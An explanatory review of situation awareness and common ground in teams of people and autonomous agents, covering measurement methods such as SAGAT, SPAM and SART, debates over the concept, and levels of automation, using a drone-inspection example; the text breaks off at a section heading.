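# Shared situation awareness in teams of people and autonomous agents

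## What situation awareness and common ground mean in a team of people and machines

Situation awareness is a person's up-to-date knowledge of a changing situation: what is there, what it means for the task, and what will probably happen next. The idea developed in military aviation, and researchers have since applied it to air traffic control, ship navigation, nuclear power plants and hospitals. An agent is a machine or program that selects and carries out actions towards a goal with some independence. When a person works with an agent, each has a picture of the situation, and the work of each depends partly on the other's picture.

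Suppose an operator is supervising a drone that is inspecting a power line. Halfway along, the drone turns left and leaves the line. The operator can see on a map where it is and which way it is heading. To understand why it turned, the operator also needs to know that a headwind has drained the battery faster than planned and that the drone is flying to the nearest landing site. In a minute, on its current heading, the drone will cross the path of a helicopter that its sensors have not detected.

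The engineer Mica Endsley published the standard definition of situation awareness in 1988, and *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies committee report on research for the US military, adopts it. Endsley distinguishes three levels. Level 1 is perceiving the relevant elements of the situation, such as the drone's position, heading and battery charge. Level 2 is comprehending what those elements mean, and level 3 is projecting their state in the near future. An operator can easily reach level 1 without level 2, for instance by reading every number on the screen correctly but mistaking the turn for a malfunction. Only an operator who reaches level 3 will think of the helicopter in time to act.

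### Awareness, mental models, attention and decisions

Situation awareness is knowledge of the present and the near future, whereas a mental model is lasting knowledge of how a system or a partner works. The operator knows from training that this type of drone abandons its route when its charge drops below a reserve level, which is part of a mental model. Situation awareness is knowing that the charge is low now and that the drone has just abandoned its route. The operator needs the mental model to infer that the drone did so because its charge was low.

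In *Supporting Human-AI Teams* (2023), Endsley concludes from this difference that a display of what an agent is doing and is about to do supports situation awareness, while an explanation of something it has already done mostly helps to build a mental model. When the division of labor is fixed, an operator can learn once who does what, and that knowledge belongs to the mental model. The National Academies committee points out that when responsibilities pass back and forth between person and agent during the work, the operator has to keep track of them as they change. Knowing who does what then becomes part of situation awareness.

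Attention is the selection of some information over the rest. The operator may look at the battery gauge without taking in the reading, or may still know the wind speed long after looking away. Attention affects what the operator knows, and that knowledge in turn affects where they look next.

The decision that follows is a separate matter again. An operator who understands everything about the drone may still choose badly, or may have no control that would help. Another who has misread the situation completely may give an order that happens to save the aircraft. Critics of the concept have complained that researchers infer lost awareness from a bad outcome and then explain the bad outcome by the lost awareness. The complaint is fair wherever nobody has established what the operator knew independently of what the operator did. (Some theorists also doubt that awareness sits in individual heads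 at all, and place it in the whole system of people and instruments.)

### What the members of a team have to agree on

In 1995 Endsley extended the idea to teams, defining team situation awareness as the degree to which every member has the awareness that his or her responsibilities require. By this definition, a team falls short if a member lacks information he or she needs, even if another member has it. In 2001 Endsley and Jones added shared situation awareness, the degree to which members have the same awareness of the things they all need to know.

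Ambulance work shows the difference. A dispatcher needs to know which ambulances are free, a paramedic needs the patient's blood pressure, and a nurse at the receiving hospital needs to know which beds are open. None of them gains much from knowing everything the others know, but all three need to know when the ambulance will arrive. If the paramedic expects to arrive in five minutes and the nurse expects the ambulance in twenty, nobody will be at the door to meet it. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), which applies Endsley's definitions to emergency medical services, notes that people who agree on this common part can adjust to one another without having to talk about it.

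The drone and its operator also need to share only some of their information. The operator doesn't need the rotor speeds, which the software corrects many times a second, and the software doesn't need information about which client is waiting for the pictures. Both need the landing site, the remaining flight time and the limits of the airspace, and their information on these has to match. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, make a similar point about shared mental models. Passing all information to everyone would waste computing power and bandwidth, and it would centralize the team's knowledge so completely that there would be little reason to have several members.

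How much awareness team members need to share depends on how closely their work is linked. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, sorted 53 experimental papers into five types of team, partly on this basis. On their scale, which comes from organizational psychology, members may contribute separately to one result, act in sequence, trade work back and forth in pairs, or all work together at once. A drone and a person who each photograph half of a site need to agree on little more than the boundary. If the drone has to light the spot where the person is climbing, they need to agree continually on a great deal.

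An operator and an agent can agree and still be wrong. If both rely on a chart that shows an outdated height for a mast, they will agree on the height, but the drone may still hit the mast.

Agreement may also not last. *Visioning Human-Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) considers agents built on large language models, which can plan and use other software over long stretches of work. Such an agent may revise its plan midway or produce fluent statements whose basis in evidence is hard to judge. It may also behave differently from one session to the next because a developer has updated the model or its stored memory has changed. An operator's understanding of the agent can therefore be right one week and wrong the next, with nothing on the screen to show the change. The paper's argument is conceptual and has no experiment to support it, although the point about updates hardly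 needs one.

### Common ground

Research on conversation approaches agreement differently, through common ground, which Clark and Brennan (1991) define in *Grounding in Communication* as mutual knowledge, beliefs and assumptions. Their opening example is two people playing a Mozart duet on the piano, who must play the same piece and keep time with each other. The pair cannot begin without a vast amount of common ground.

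Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004), in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, extended the idea from conversation to teamwork, where common ground is the mutual knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that support interdependent action. In one of their cases, a junior anesthesiologist in an operating room has treated a sudden drop in a patient's heart rate, and the rate has risen too high. The senior anesthesiologist returns, glances at the monitors and remarks that the patient is "nice and tachycardic" (the heart is beating too fast). The junior replies that this is better than bradycardic (too slow). The reply is enough for the senior doctor to correct his understanding of what happened, because both know the operation and which of the two conditions is worse in it.

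Common ground is mutual, so it requires more than shared situation awareness. Suppose the headwind drops. The operator sees this on a weather feed, and the drone's sensors detect it. Their information matches, so they have shared situation awareness of the wind. But the operator doesn't know whether the drone has detected the change, and may waste time sending an unnecessary correction or hold back one that the drone needs. For the wind to be common ground, each must have the information about it, the information that the other has it, the information that the other has that second piece of information, and so on without end.

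People rely on an event that was plain to both of them rather than working through an infinite list. If the drone sends a message about the wind and the operator acknowledges it, each has a basis for treating the wind as known to both. Conversation researchers call this kind of exchange grounding.

The National Academies committee notes that common ground has served as another name for shared situation awareness. The two overlap heavily, but common ground is broader. Klein and colleagues divide it into what the partners bring with them (conventions, training, knowledge of each other's habits), the events they have been through together, and the current state of the activity. Only the current state corresponds closely to situation awareness, while what the partners bring with them is more like a shared mental model. Klein and colleagues also stress that common ground is a process of testing,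 updating and repairing mutual understanding, whereas Endsley's definitions describe a state that a researcher can score.

The two fields therefore use different methods. Conversation researchers study what people say to each other and how they show that they have understood. Researchers on situation awareness work out what each role needs to know, then test whether the person in that role knows it. The committee considers this testing an advantage, because some researchers have found that common ground is hard to apply in practice and has few measures. The advantage is real, but two partners can give matching answers without either knowing what the other knows. The case of the wind suggests that researchers should ask about that too.

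### The task, the agent and the teamwork

An operator who works with an agent has to keep track of more than the outside world. *Supporting Human-AI Teams* divides the information that a mixed team has to share into taskwork, the agent and teamwork. Taskwork awareness concerns the job itself, including the wind, the power line and the helicopter. Agent awareness concerns the machine. The National Academies committee's list of topics for research on people's awareness of AI systems gives a good idea of what this covers. The list includes the system's status, the validity of its data, its confidence, its ability to do the task and its projected actions. Teamwork awareness concerns how the partners have divided the work and how far each has got. For example, the operator needs to know whether the drone has taken over the choice of landing site or is waiting for approval.

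An operator can do well on one of these and badly on another. Someone who has been watching the weather may not notice that the drone's estimate of its own position is drifting. Missing the helicopter could also be a failure of teamwork awareness, if the operator assumes that the drone is looking out for other aircraft and the drone's designers left that job to the operator.

### Tool or teammate

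Many machines require none of this. A soldier may depend heavily on a gun, a helmet and a map, but the National Academies committee does not count these as team members. To be a member, a machine must work interdependently with the others and have some autonomy in how it does its part. The degree of autonomy depends on the task. A spacecraft that switches itself into safe mode when it detects a fault has high autonomy for that action, while a person who may act only on an order has low autonomy for the action ordered.

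Lyons and colleagues illustrate the difference by comparing an autopilot with a robotic wingman. A pilot sets heading and altitude on the autopilot much as one picks a floor in an elevator, and can easily verify that it works. The same pilot would likely balk at flying a dangerous mission with an autonomous drone in place of a trusted human wingman. Lyons and colleagues set five conditions for a human-autonomy team: the machine has a high level of agency, it communicates, its messages convey its intent, it shares mental models with the person, and the two depend on each other's work. They also concede that the line between automation and autonomy depends on who is judging. The inspection drone is arguably automation while it follows the programmed line and autonomous once it picks its own landing site.

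People have long disagreed about whether to call such a machine a "teammate". *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) traces the disagreement to two pioneers of computing, J. C. R. Licklider, who imagined a symbiosis of people and computers, and Douglas Engelbart, who wanted computers to amplify the human intellect. The best-known critic of the word today is the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman. In *Human-Centered AI* (2022), Shneiderman doubts that designers can deliver what "teammate" promises and worries that users will end up "misled, deceived, and disappointed". Shneiderman prefers "supertools", "tele-bots" or "active appliances", terms that make it clear that the machine serves the person's goals and the person stays in control. In *Can AI Make the Team*, published in Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni objects that even "partner" anthropomorphizes AI.

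The National Academies committee granted that these arguments have merit and that the AI systems of 2022 fell well short of being good teammates, but it kept the word. It reasoned that a team member need not be human, since soldiers have long worked with dogs and birds, and that calling a machine a member does not give it equal authority or responsibility. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) develops the comparison with dogs. It argues that AI systems are not agents in the way people are, but that people who work with them should treat them as a handler treats a working dog, as a partner that may do something unexpected and that the handler is responsible for.

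There is little evidence on how the word affects people. Lyons and colleagues describe a survey in which about a third of workers regarded the "intelligent" technology they used as a teammate. This finding concerns perception and doesn't show whether those workers did their jobs any better. *What's in a Name?* (2026) observes that adoption of the term has outpaced the evidence about it. Researchers also use it loosely. While screening the literature, Hughes and Habli excluded 111 of 252 papers because they used "human-AI teaming" only to refer to the performance of a system that included both people and AI, without describing the setup further.

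Shneiderman's worry about the word "teammate" is especially relevant to situation awareness. A human wingman who saw a helicopter would mention it. Calling the drone a teammate could encourage the operator to expect the same of it, and so to mistakenly take its silence to mean that the sky is clear. But if the drone were called a supertool, it could still change course by itself, and the operator would still need to know where it is going.

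When applied to an agent, "awareness" refers to the representations that the agent keeps and acts on. In a footnote, the National Academies committee limits its phrase "AI self-awareness" to a system's ability to track its own performance and capabilities, with no implication of consciousness. In this sense, the drone is aware of the wind if it stores an estimate of the wind and uses that estimate to compute its route, but not if it only writes the wind speed to a log that it never uses in later computations.

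## How individual and shared awareness are measured

Researchers can't directly observe what an operator knows, so most methods of measuring situation awareness rely on asking questions, either about the situation or about how well the operator thinks they understood it. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 systematic reviews covering at least 477 studies in total, lists 38 tools. Some use ratings by trained observers or physiological signals such as eye movements. The best known tools, SAGAT, SPAM and SART, all involve asking the operator questions, but at different times and about different things.

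### SAGAT

In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), researchers stop a simulation, turn off the screens, and test the operator's awareness of the situation. Endsley developed it in the 1980s for work on fighter aircraft and described the procedure in a chapter of *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (Garland and Endsley, 1995).

Most of the work comes before the flight. The researcher analyzes the operator's job to identify what the operator needs to know at each of the three levels, then writes a bank of questions based on that analysis. For the inspection drone, the questions might cover its current charge (level 1), whether that charge is enough to finish the line (level 2) and where the drone will be in two minutes (level 3). The operator then practices the procedure in three to five trial freezes.

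During the trial, the simulation stops at a moment the operator cannot predict, and the screens go blank. The operator answers a random selection of questions from the bank, guessing where unsure. After a fixed time, such as two minutes, the simulation resumes. The computer records the true state of the simulation at the freeze, and an expert with all the information answers the questions about what the situation means that the computer cannot settle. An operator's answer is right if it falls within a set tolerance, for example within 10 miles per hour of the actual speed. A skipped question counts as wrong. Endsley has found that 30 to 60 answers per question are enough to compare one design with another.

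The random timing of the freezes and the random choice of questions both prevent the operator from preparing. If the freezes always coincide with certain events, pilots work out the pattern. If every question were about the battery, the operator would watch the battery and neglect the sky, and the apparent gain in awareness would only be a shift in attention.

The usual objection is that the freezes disturb the work. Endsley tested this with six former fighter pilots, who flew 90 simulated combat missions. In a third of the missions the pilots knew that no freeze would come, in a third she warned them of a possible freeze that never came, and in a third she warned them and a freeze did come. The numbers of aircraft they shot down and lost did not differ significantly between these conditions. But an experiment with six pilots could easily miss a small effect, and this one measured performance,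 not awareness. In 1995, Nadine Sarter and David Woods raised a subtler worry, that the questions themselves may remind people of things and so change the awareness the researcher wants to measure. *Measuring Situation Awareness* treats this as still unresolved.

SAGAT also gives no credit to an operator who has forgotten the drone's charge but knows exactly which gauge to check. Its results depend on how well the experts chose the questions. It can only be used when the task can be paused, which rules out flying a real drone in a headwind.

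### SPAM

In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the screens stay on and the work continues. The operator gets a signal that a question is waiting and accepts it when ready. The question then appears, such as whether the drone will reach its landing site with charge to spare, and the researcher records the answer and how long it took. An operator who already knows the answer should respond at once, one who knows where to look should take slightly longer, and one who has lost track should take longest. The delay before accepting the question gives a rough measure of workload.

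Letting operators choose when to take a question biases the results, because they will put it off until they are less busy, and awareness is probably worst when they are busy. Response times also depend on how much else the operator has to do, and several studies have found that SPAM scores vary with workload. A question can also prompt the operator to look for the answer. Someone asked about other aircraft may look for the helicopter for the first time, find it and answer correctly.

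Endsley compared the two methods in a 2021 meta-analysis. Across 152 studies, SAGAT detected an expected difference in awareness, such as between two displays or between novices and experts, 85.5 percent of the time. In the 64 studies that followed the procedure properly, it did so 94 percent of the time. SPAM detected such differences 64 percent of the time. Six of 15 studies found that SPAM harmed performance or raised workload, while none of 11 found this for SAGAT.

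These figures probably make SAGAT look better than it is. *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* (Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) points out that Endsley counted a study as a success if at least one of its results was significant. Researchers often analyze SAGAT question by question, which gives it more chances of a significant result than a measure that uses a single average response time. Endsley also invented SAGAT, and *Measuring Situation Awareness* notes that the evidence for its validity comes from her own syntheses, although these draw on more than 200 studies by many different researchers. The review still recommends SAGAT as the best current practice. That seems right for simulator studies, because there is little evidence for most of the alternatives.

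### SART and other self-ratings

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) asks operators to rate their own experience after the task. R. M. Taylor developed it at Farnborough in Britain from interviews with aircrew, and describes it in the same 1995 volume. The operator gives ten ratings, which fall into three groups. Demand (D) covers how complex, variable and unstable the situation was. Supply (S) covers the attention the operator had available, including alertness, concentration and spare mental capacity. Understanding (U) covers the quantity and quality of the information and how familiar the situation was. The overall score is

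SA = U − (D − S)

where each letter stands for the average rating in its group.

Suppose the drone's operator rates understanding at 5, demand at 6 and supply at 4. The score is 5 − (6 − 4) = 3. On a calm day, the operator rates demand at 2 and gives the same ratings for understanding and supply, so the score rises to 5 − (2 − 4) = 7. The operator understood both flights equally well, so the difference in score comes entirely from the workload.

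Taylor defends the mixture by arguing that aircrew introduced the term and included the management of attention in their own accounts of it. But if workload is part of the score, researchers can't use the score to find out how workload affects awareness. *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (Endsley, Dixon and colleagues, 2024) examined both in people operating unmanned vehicles on an inspection task. Awareness fell by about 20 percent as workload rose. Under SART's formula, the score would have fallen somewhat even if awareness had not changed.

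A more basic problem with self-ratings is that an operator who does not know a helicopter is nearby has no reason to rate their own awareness low. In a 2020 meta-analysis, Endsley found that most studies showed no significant correlation between SART and SAGAT or SPAM scores, though a few showed a moderate one. Self-ratings did correlate with workload and confidence. In one study that tested people's answers and asked how sure they were, SART scores rose with confidence but fell as accuracy increased.

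The outcome of a task also influences self-ratings. Taylor reports that SART scores have accounted for 30 to 40 percent of the variation in performance, but people who rate themselves after a successful flight tend to remember having understood it. Self-ratings are popular because they are easy to collect and don't interrupt the task, and they are a legitimate measure of confidence. Operators who are sure of a wrong answer are less likely to check it than those who have doubts, so it is useful to measure both what operators know and how sure they are.

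### Putting the same question to both partners

To measure team situation awareness, a researcher asks each member about what their own job requires. To measure shared situation awareness, the researcher asks both partners the same question at the same moment and compares their answers. When several people take part in one simulation, Endsley instructs researchers to freeze it for everyone, forbid talking, and restart it for everyone together. Questions about shared awareness must leave out anything only one partner needs, such as rotor speeds, or the pair will look badly coordinated without good reason.

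Suppose a researcher freezes a simulated inspection and asks the operator and the drone ten such questions. Both answer the same six correctly, including those about the landing site and the remaining flight time. Only the operator knows about the helicopter, and only the drone has the right figures for the wind at its altitude and the charge it must keep in reserve. On the last question, both give the same wrong figure for the height of the mast on the outdated chart.

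| | Questions | Person right | Agent right | Same answer | Same answer and right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Only the person right | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the agent right | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 6 |

The person scores 7 and the agent 8. They agree on 7 questions, but on only 6 are they agreed and correct.

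Shared errors are dangerous because people usually check their answers when they disagree. The partners differ on three questions, and comparing those answers would show that one of them had made a mistake on each. Comparing answers on the mast would instead make the operator surer of a wrong figure, because the drone's figure matches it, even though they match only because both partners consulted the same chart. A researcher who scored agreement alone would count the mast as a success.

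Two partners who never communicated would still agree on many answers if both were well informed, so even the 6 needs careful interpretation. If the person is right 70 percent of the time and the agent 80 percent, and their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 0.7 × 0.8 = 56 percent of the questions, or 5.6 out of ten. The pair in the example scores only slightly higher. To show that a new display had made the partners' understanding of the situation more alike, a researcher would have to find more overlap than their separate scores predict. The form of the questions also matters, because two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match, whereas an identical wrong figure for the height of a mast suggests a common source.

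Endsley's 2021 meta-analysis found that shared awareness calculated from SAGAT answers predicted how well teams performed. Scoring a person together with a machine is also difficult because researchers need a way to get answers from the machine.

### What it means to ask an agent

A researcher can read an agent's stored state or ask the agent questions in words. For the drone, reading the state is simpler. When the freeze begins, the software saves its landing site, charge estimate and predicted position, and the researcher scores these with the same tolerance as the operator's answers. Each saved value has to be the one the software uses to plan the route. Some questions will have no matching stored value. For example, the drone may hold figures for charge and distance without computing anything that corresponds to "we can't finish the line". The researcher has to decide in advance whether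 to work out an answer from the figures or treat the question as skipped, which SAGAT counts as wrong.

An agent built on a language model can answer questions in words, but each answer is a new output and may not match the information that determined the agent's last action. The question also becomes part of the text the model works from, so it can change what the agent does next, much as a SAGAT question may remind a pilot of something. One way to avoid this is to save the agent's state and question a copy while the original continues.

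Whichever method researchers use, they need a source of correct answers that is independent of the operator. In the 1995 volume, Stephen Collier and Knut Follesø describe a version of SAGAT for nuclear control rooms. They asked operators about trends, such as whether the level in a vessel was rising or falling, and scored the replies against the simulator's logs. They also counted false alarms, so that operators gained nothing by reporting changes everywhere. A simulator's log records the true state of the simulated plant, but the log of a real plant or drone records only what the sensors registered. A researcher who scored against that log would mark an operator wrong for correctly doubting a faulty gauge.

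### How well awareness predicts performance

If awareness matters, people who have more of it should on the whole do better. Endsley's 2021 synthesis seemed to confirm this, with average correlations between awareness and performance of 0.46 for SAGAT and 0.41 for SPAM. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rise together perfectly, and 0 that they have no linear relation.)

Bakdash and colleagues showed that the method of selection had inflated these averages. Endsley had left out every result that was not at least close to statistical significance, arguing that not all awareness is relevant to every measure of performance. That is reasonable, but a researcher has to decide what is relevant before seeing the results. When Bakdash and colleagues included all 241 correlations reported in 38 of the 46 papers, the overall average dropped from 0.46 to 0.29. Squaring these averages gives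 the share of the variation in performance that awareness accounts for, which fell from about 21 percent to about 8 percent. Even 0.29 may be too high, since 14 of the papers mentioned further results without giving figures, usually because they were not significant.

Endsley also gave each paper a full score for predicting performance if it contained at least one significant result. Bakdash and colleagues calculated that with a true correlation of 0.29 and 24 participants, the median in these papers, a single test has a 41 percent chance of reaching significance. A paper that reports three independent tests has about a 79 percent chance (1 − (1 − 0.41)³) of getting at least one significant result.

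Bakdash (2021) and five coauthors searched the literature systematically and found 678 correlations between situation awareness and performance in 77 papers. The average was 0.26, and individual results could plausibly range from −0.15 to 0.60. Yuan and colleagues (2026) published the most recent meta-analysis, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness*, in the journal *Ergonomics*. They combined 265 effect sizes from 87 studies dated 2000 to 2024 and found a moderate positive association. Bakdash and coauthors call their average weak, but psychologists conventionally call a correlation of 0.3 medium, so the two teams may differ more in how they describe the correlation than in the size they found.

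The wide spread is at least as important as the average, and some of it is easy to explain. In sport, SAGAT scores have not predicted results well, presumably because strength and speed count for so much. Awareness also does not always lead to the expected action. In a simulator study from the 1995 volume, airline crews could overhear on the radio that another aircraft was still on the runway where they were about to land. The obvious response was to abandon the landing, but crews often asked the controller or each other about it first. A score based on action alone would have underrated what they knew. Unreliable questions also weaken the measured correlation.

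Automation can also weaken the link between awareness and performance. If a drone flies the whole line without a fault, the result will be good whether or not the operator is paying attention. The operator's awareness affects the result only when something goes wrong that the operator can fix, so an experiment in which little goes wrong will show almost no link. Designers therefore can't treat a better awareness score as proof of better performance, and have to measure both in trials that include some failures.

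### The dispute over the concept

Some researchers question the concept of situation awareness itself, not just the choice of measure. In papers from 2002 and 2004, Sidney Dekker, David Woods and Erik Hollnagel argued that situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation are folk models, everyday notions that lack a strong empirical foundation and that no evidence could prove wrong. On this view, it is circular to explain a missed helicopter by lost awareness. Dekker later objected on moral grounds that investigators use "loss of situation awareness" to blame the people involved in an accident.

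Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that many experiments support all three concepts. Researchers can measure them through behavior, physiology and ratings and can model them on a computer, and the results are distinct from performance. Researchers can also check situation awareness against the actual state of the world.

The reply answers the charge of circularity, at least where researchers settle their questions and right answers in advance. It is less convincing as a defense of the larger claim that awareness is a critical cause of good performance. Endsley chose only the significant results, which comes close to what the critics had described, because a theory tested that way can hardly fail. Bakdash and coauthors included all the results and showed that the claim could be tested, but they found weaker support for it than its supporters had reported. They suggest that the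 major theories may need revising.

Neville Stanton, Paul Salmon and their colleagues accept the concept of awareness but dispute where others locate it. *Distributed situation awareness in dynamic systems* (Stanton, Stewart et al., 2006) proposed that awareness belongs to the whole system of people and equipment. The paper describes a system's awareness as a network of information to which each member contributes. Members keep the network up to date through exchanges, called transactions, between people, between devices, or between people and devices.

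Stanton, Salmon and Walker, in *State-of-the-science review of Situation Awareness Models*, apply this to the crash of Air France flight 447. The aircraft's systems lost the correct airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected, and the crew did not know why or how to recover. A test of the pilots alone would have shown that they were confused, but not that the failure had begun in the instruments and spread from there.

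The distributed account also rejects the idea of shared awareness. Two pilots who hear the same instruction from air traffic control use it differently, because one is flying and the other is monitoring. Stanton and colleagues conclude that each pilot takes something different but compatible from the instruction, and that safety depends on this compatibility. Similarly, the operator needs the drone's landing site to keep people away from it, while the software needs it to steer.

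Endsley argued in *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015) that the criticisms of her model misread it. Critics had called the model static, for instance, but it includes a feedback loop in which people act on a situation and gather new information from it. Her view of teams is closer to that of Stanton and colleagues than it sounds, because her shared awareness covers only what both members need to know and leaves them free to use it for different ends. They do disagree about devices. Endsley treats awareness as something a person has, so an unread gauge adds nothing to it, whereas Stanton and colleagues think the gauge already holds part of the system's awareness.

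These positions lead to different measurements. Suppose the drone has passed dangerously close to the helicopter. Endsley, or Parasuraman and colleagues, would want to rerun the flight in a simulator, freeze it a minute before the encounter and ask the operator what other aircraft were near and where the drone was heading. A researcher who accepts the folk-model critique would more likely describe particular events without a general score, such as when the operator last looked at the airspace display, what it showed then and what the operator did next.

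Stanton and colleagues would analyze the whole system, tracing whether and how information about the helicopter moved between air traffic control, the display, the operator and the drone. They draw these traces as networks linking each piece of information to the people and devices that use it. (A related school, interactive team cognition, looks for a team's thinking in its communication.) The networks are well suited to finding a missing link, such as a traffic feed that reaches the operator's screen but not the drone's software. They are harder to turn into a number for comparing two designs, and *Measuring Situation Awareness* found few tools that measure system-level awareness.

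## Stages and levels of automation and what they do to the operator's awareness

Automation changes what operators have to do, and so what they know. If the inspection drone's software detects the helicopter and draws its predicted path on the map, the operator learns about an aircraft that might otherwise have come as a surprise. If the software also picks a detour and flies it, the operator has no reason to think about the helicopter, and may not notice if the detour goes wrong.

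*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gives designers the standard framework for deciding which parts of a job to automate and how far.

### The four stages

The framework splits a job into four functions, based on a simple account in which people take in information, work out what it means, decide what to do and do it. A machine can take over any of these, wholly or in part. Later researchers call the functions stages.

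Information acquisition means sensing and recording data. A radar that sweeps the sky in a fixed pattern is a simple form of it. A more advanced display sorts aircraft by urgency or highlights one that may be in trouble, and a still more advanced one shows only the aircraft it has selected. A controller can catch a mistake in highlighting because the other aircraft are still on the screen, but an aircraft that is wrongly filtered out doesn't appear at all.

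Information analysis means drawing conclusions from the data, for instance by projecting an aircraft's track into the future or combining several readings into one value. Decision selection is choosing what to do, and action implementation is doing it. Much of the later research depends on the distinction between analysis and decision selection. For example, predicting that two aircraft will pass within three miles of each other is analysis, while recommending that one of them climb 1,000 feet is decision selection.

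Parasuraman and colleagues use air traffic control as their main case.

| Stage | What a machine can do | What the controller still does |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Track aircraft, sort them by priority, highlight possible problems | Look over the display, including aircraft without a highlight |
| Information analysis | Project flight paths and predict which pairs will come too close | Judge whether the prediction is credible and what else it affects |
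| Decision selection | Suggest a new altitude or heading | Accept, change or reject the suggestion |
| Action implementation | Transfer an aircraft to the next sector at the press of one key | Choose when to press it |

Each stage has its own level of automation, so a system has a profile instead of a single rating. A control center might automate the first two stages heavily and leave nearly every decision to people. The paper contrasts this with THAAD, an American system for shooting down ballistic missiles. THAAD heavily automates acquisition, analysis and decision selection but automates action little, so people control firing.

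### The ten levels

For decisions and actions, the framework uses a ten-level scale that Sheridan and William Verplank devised in 1978 for remotely operated undersea vehicles.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help, so the person makes every decision and carries it out |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
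| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own rules call for it |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022) built four of these levels into a simulated mission in which one person and four drones classified soldiers as friendly, enemy or neutral. At level 1, a drone took the picture and the person did the classifying. At level 4, a message added a suggestion, such as "Stryker thinks this is an ENEMY". At level 5, the software had already filled in the classification, and the person confirmed or changed it. At level 7, the drone's classification stood unless the person went back and corrected it.

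An operator who is too busy to respond blocks the action at level 5 but lets it go ahead at level 6. From level 7 upward, the machine always acts, and the levels differ only in what the operator finds out. For information acquisition and analysis, the framework gives a range from low to high instead of numbered levels.

Shneiderman, in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), calls the scale "mind-limiting" because, on it, more automation always means less human control. Shneiderman would rate the two separately and aim for high levels of both. For example, software can control the drone's rotors while the operator chooses every photograph. The objection to the scale is fair, but it applies less to the framework, which can already describe such a drone by rating its stages separately.

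### How a designer chooses a level

A designer who uses the framework first identifies the functions a machine could take over and picks a provisional level of automation for each stage. The designer then considers how those levels would affect the operator, using Parasuraman and colleagues' four primary criteria: mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill. Next, the designer applies the secondary criteria, chiefly the reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong decision or action, then adjusts the levels and repeats the evaluation. The procedure narrows the range of sensible levels for each stage but doesn't produce a single correct answer.

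Automation usually lowers workload, but it can also add work when operators are already busy, as when a pilot has to reprogram a flight computer during an approach. Operators also gradually lose skills they don't use. A controller who has relied on software to resolve conflicts between aircraft for two years will be worse at resolving them when the software fails.

Complacency means checking automation less often than it needs. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, people handled two flight tasks manually while automation monitored the engine gauges. They missed far more of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied. When monitoring the gauges was their only task, they caught most of the failures. Complacency therefore seems to have less to do with laziness than with where busy people direct their attention. It is sensible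 for them to ignore a gauge that has been right for an hour, but they can then miss a wrong reading.

The reliability of automation and the consequences of its errors limit how much automation the primary criteria would otherwise allow. A prediction tool that is often wrong won't improve anyone's awareness, even if it suits the controller's work. For alerts, designers can move the threshold to reduce missed events and accept more false alarms, or the reverse. Risk depends on both how likely an error is and how serious its consequences would be, so a risky function needs very reliable automation or a person who can step in.

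### Why automated analysis can help and automated decisions can harm

Good automated analysis gives operators information they would otherwise have to work out. A controller who sees that two tracks will cross in six minutes has a level 3 projection without having to calculate it. The controller must still look at the surrounding traffic to decide what to do, which keeps their awareness of the rest of the situation up to date.

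Once software makes the choice, the operator no longer has that reason to look. Parasuraman and colleagues point out that people are less aware of changes made by someone or something else than of changes they make themselves. An operator who only watches decisions being made also has not weighed the information behind them. Endsley and Esin Kiris found signs of this in 1995, when they gave people an expert system, a program with built-in rules, to help with a navigation task. Under full automation, participants could still report the facts in front of them but understood less of what those facts meant. They also took longer to decide after the system failed. Endsley and Kiris attributed this mainly to participants passively receiving information instead of actively processing it, which leaves the operator out of the loop.

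Automation errors also hurt performance more when the automation recommends an action than when it only provides information. William Crocoll and Bruce Coury found this in an air defense experiment, cited by Parasuraman and colleagues, in which imperfect automation gave some participants information about an aircraft's identity and gave others a recommendation about what to do. People who receive only information have to make the decision themselves, and may notice in the process that something doesn't fit.

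For these reasons, Parasuraman and colleagues advise against high levels of decision automation where errors have serious consequences and a person may have to take over. In air traffic control, they recommend high automation of acquisition and analysis, as long as it is reliable, and low automation of high-risk decisions. They allow high automation for low-risk decisions, which gives the person time for other things, and for emergencies that leave no time for a human response. When sensors detect certain serious faults in a nuclear reactor, control rods drop into the core automatically because no operator could reliably react in time. A similar argument supports systems that pull a fighter jet up before it hits the ground. If nobody will ever have to take over, the operator's loss of awareness is no longer a reason to avoid high automation.

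Automated analysis doesn't always raise awareness, though. *Training SONAR spatial interpretation using virtual reality* (2025) describes an earlier 30-minute submarine simulation by Chen and colleagues, in which some participants had automated lines on the display to help them interpret the behavior of nearby vessels. The lines improved some judgments, such as how to classify a vessel, but participants who had them scored lower on a standard test of situation awareness. They may have attended to what the lines showed and neglected everything else, even though the lines made no decisions for them.

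### Degree of automation and the lumberjack effect

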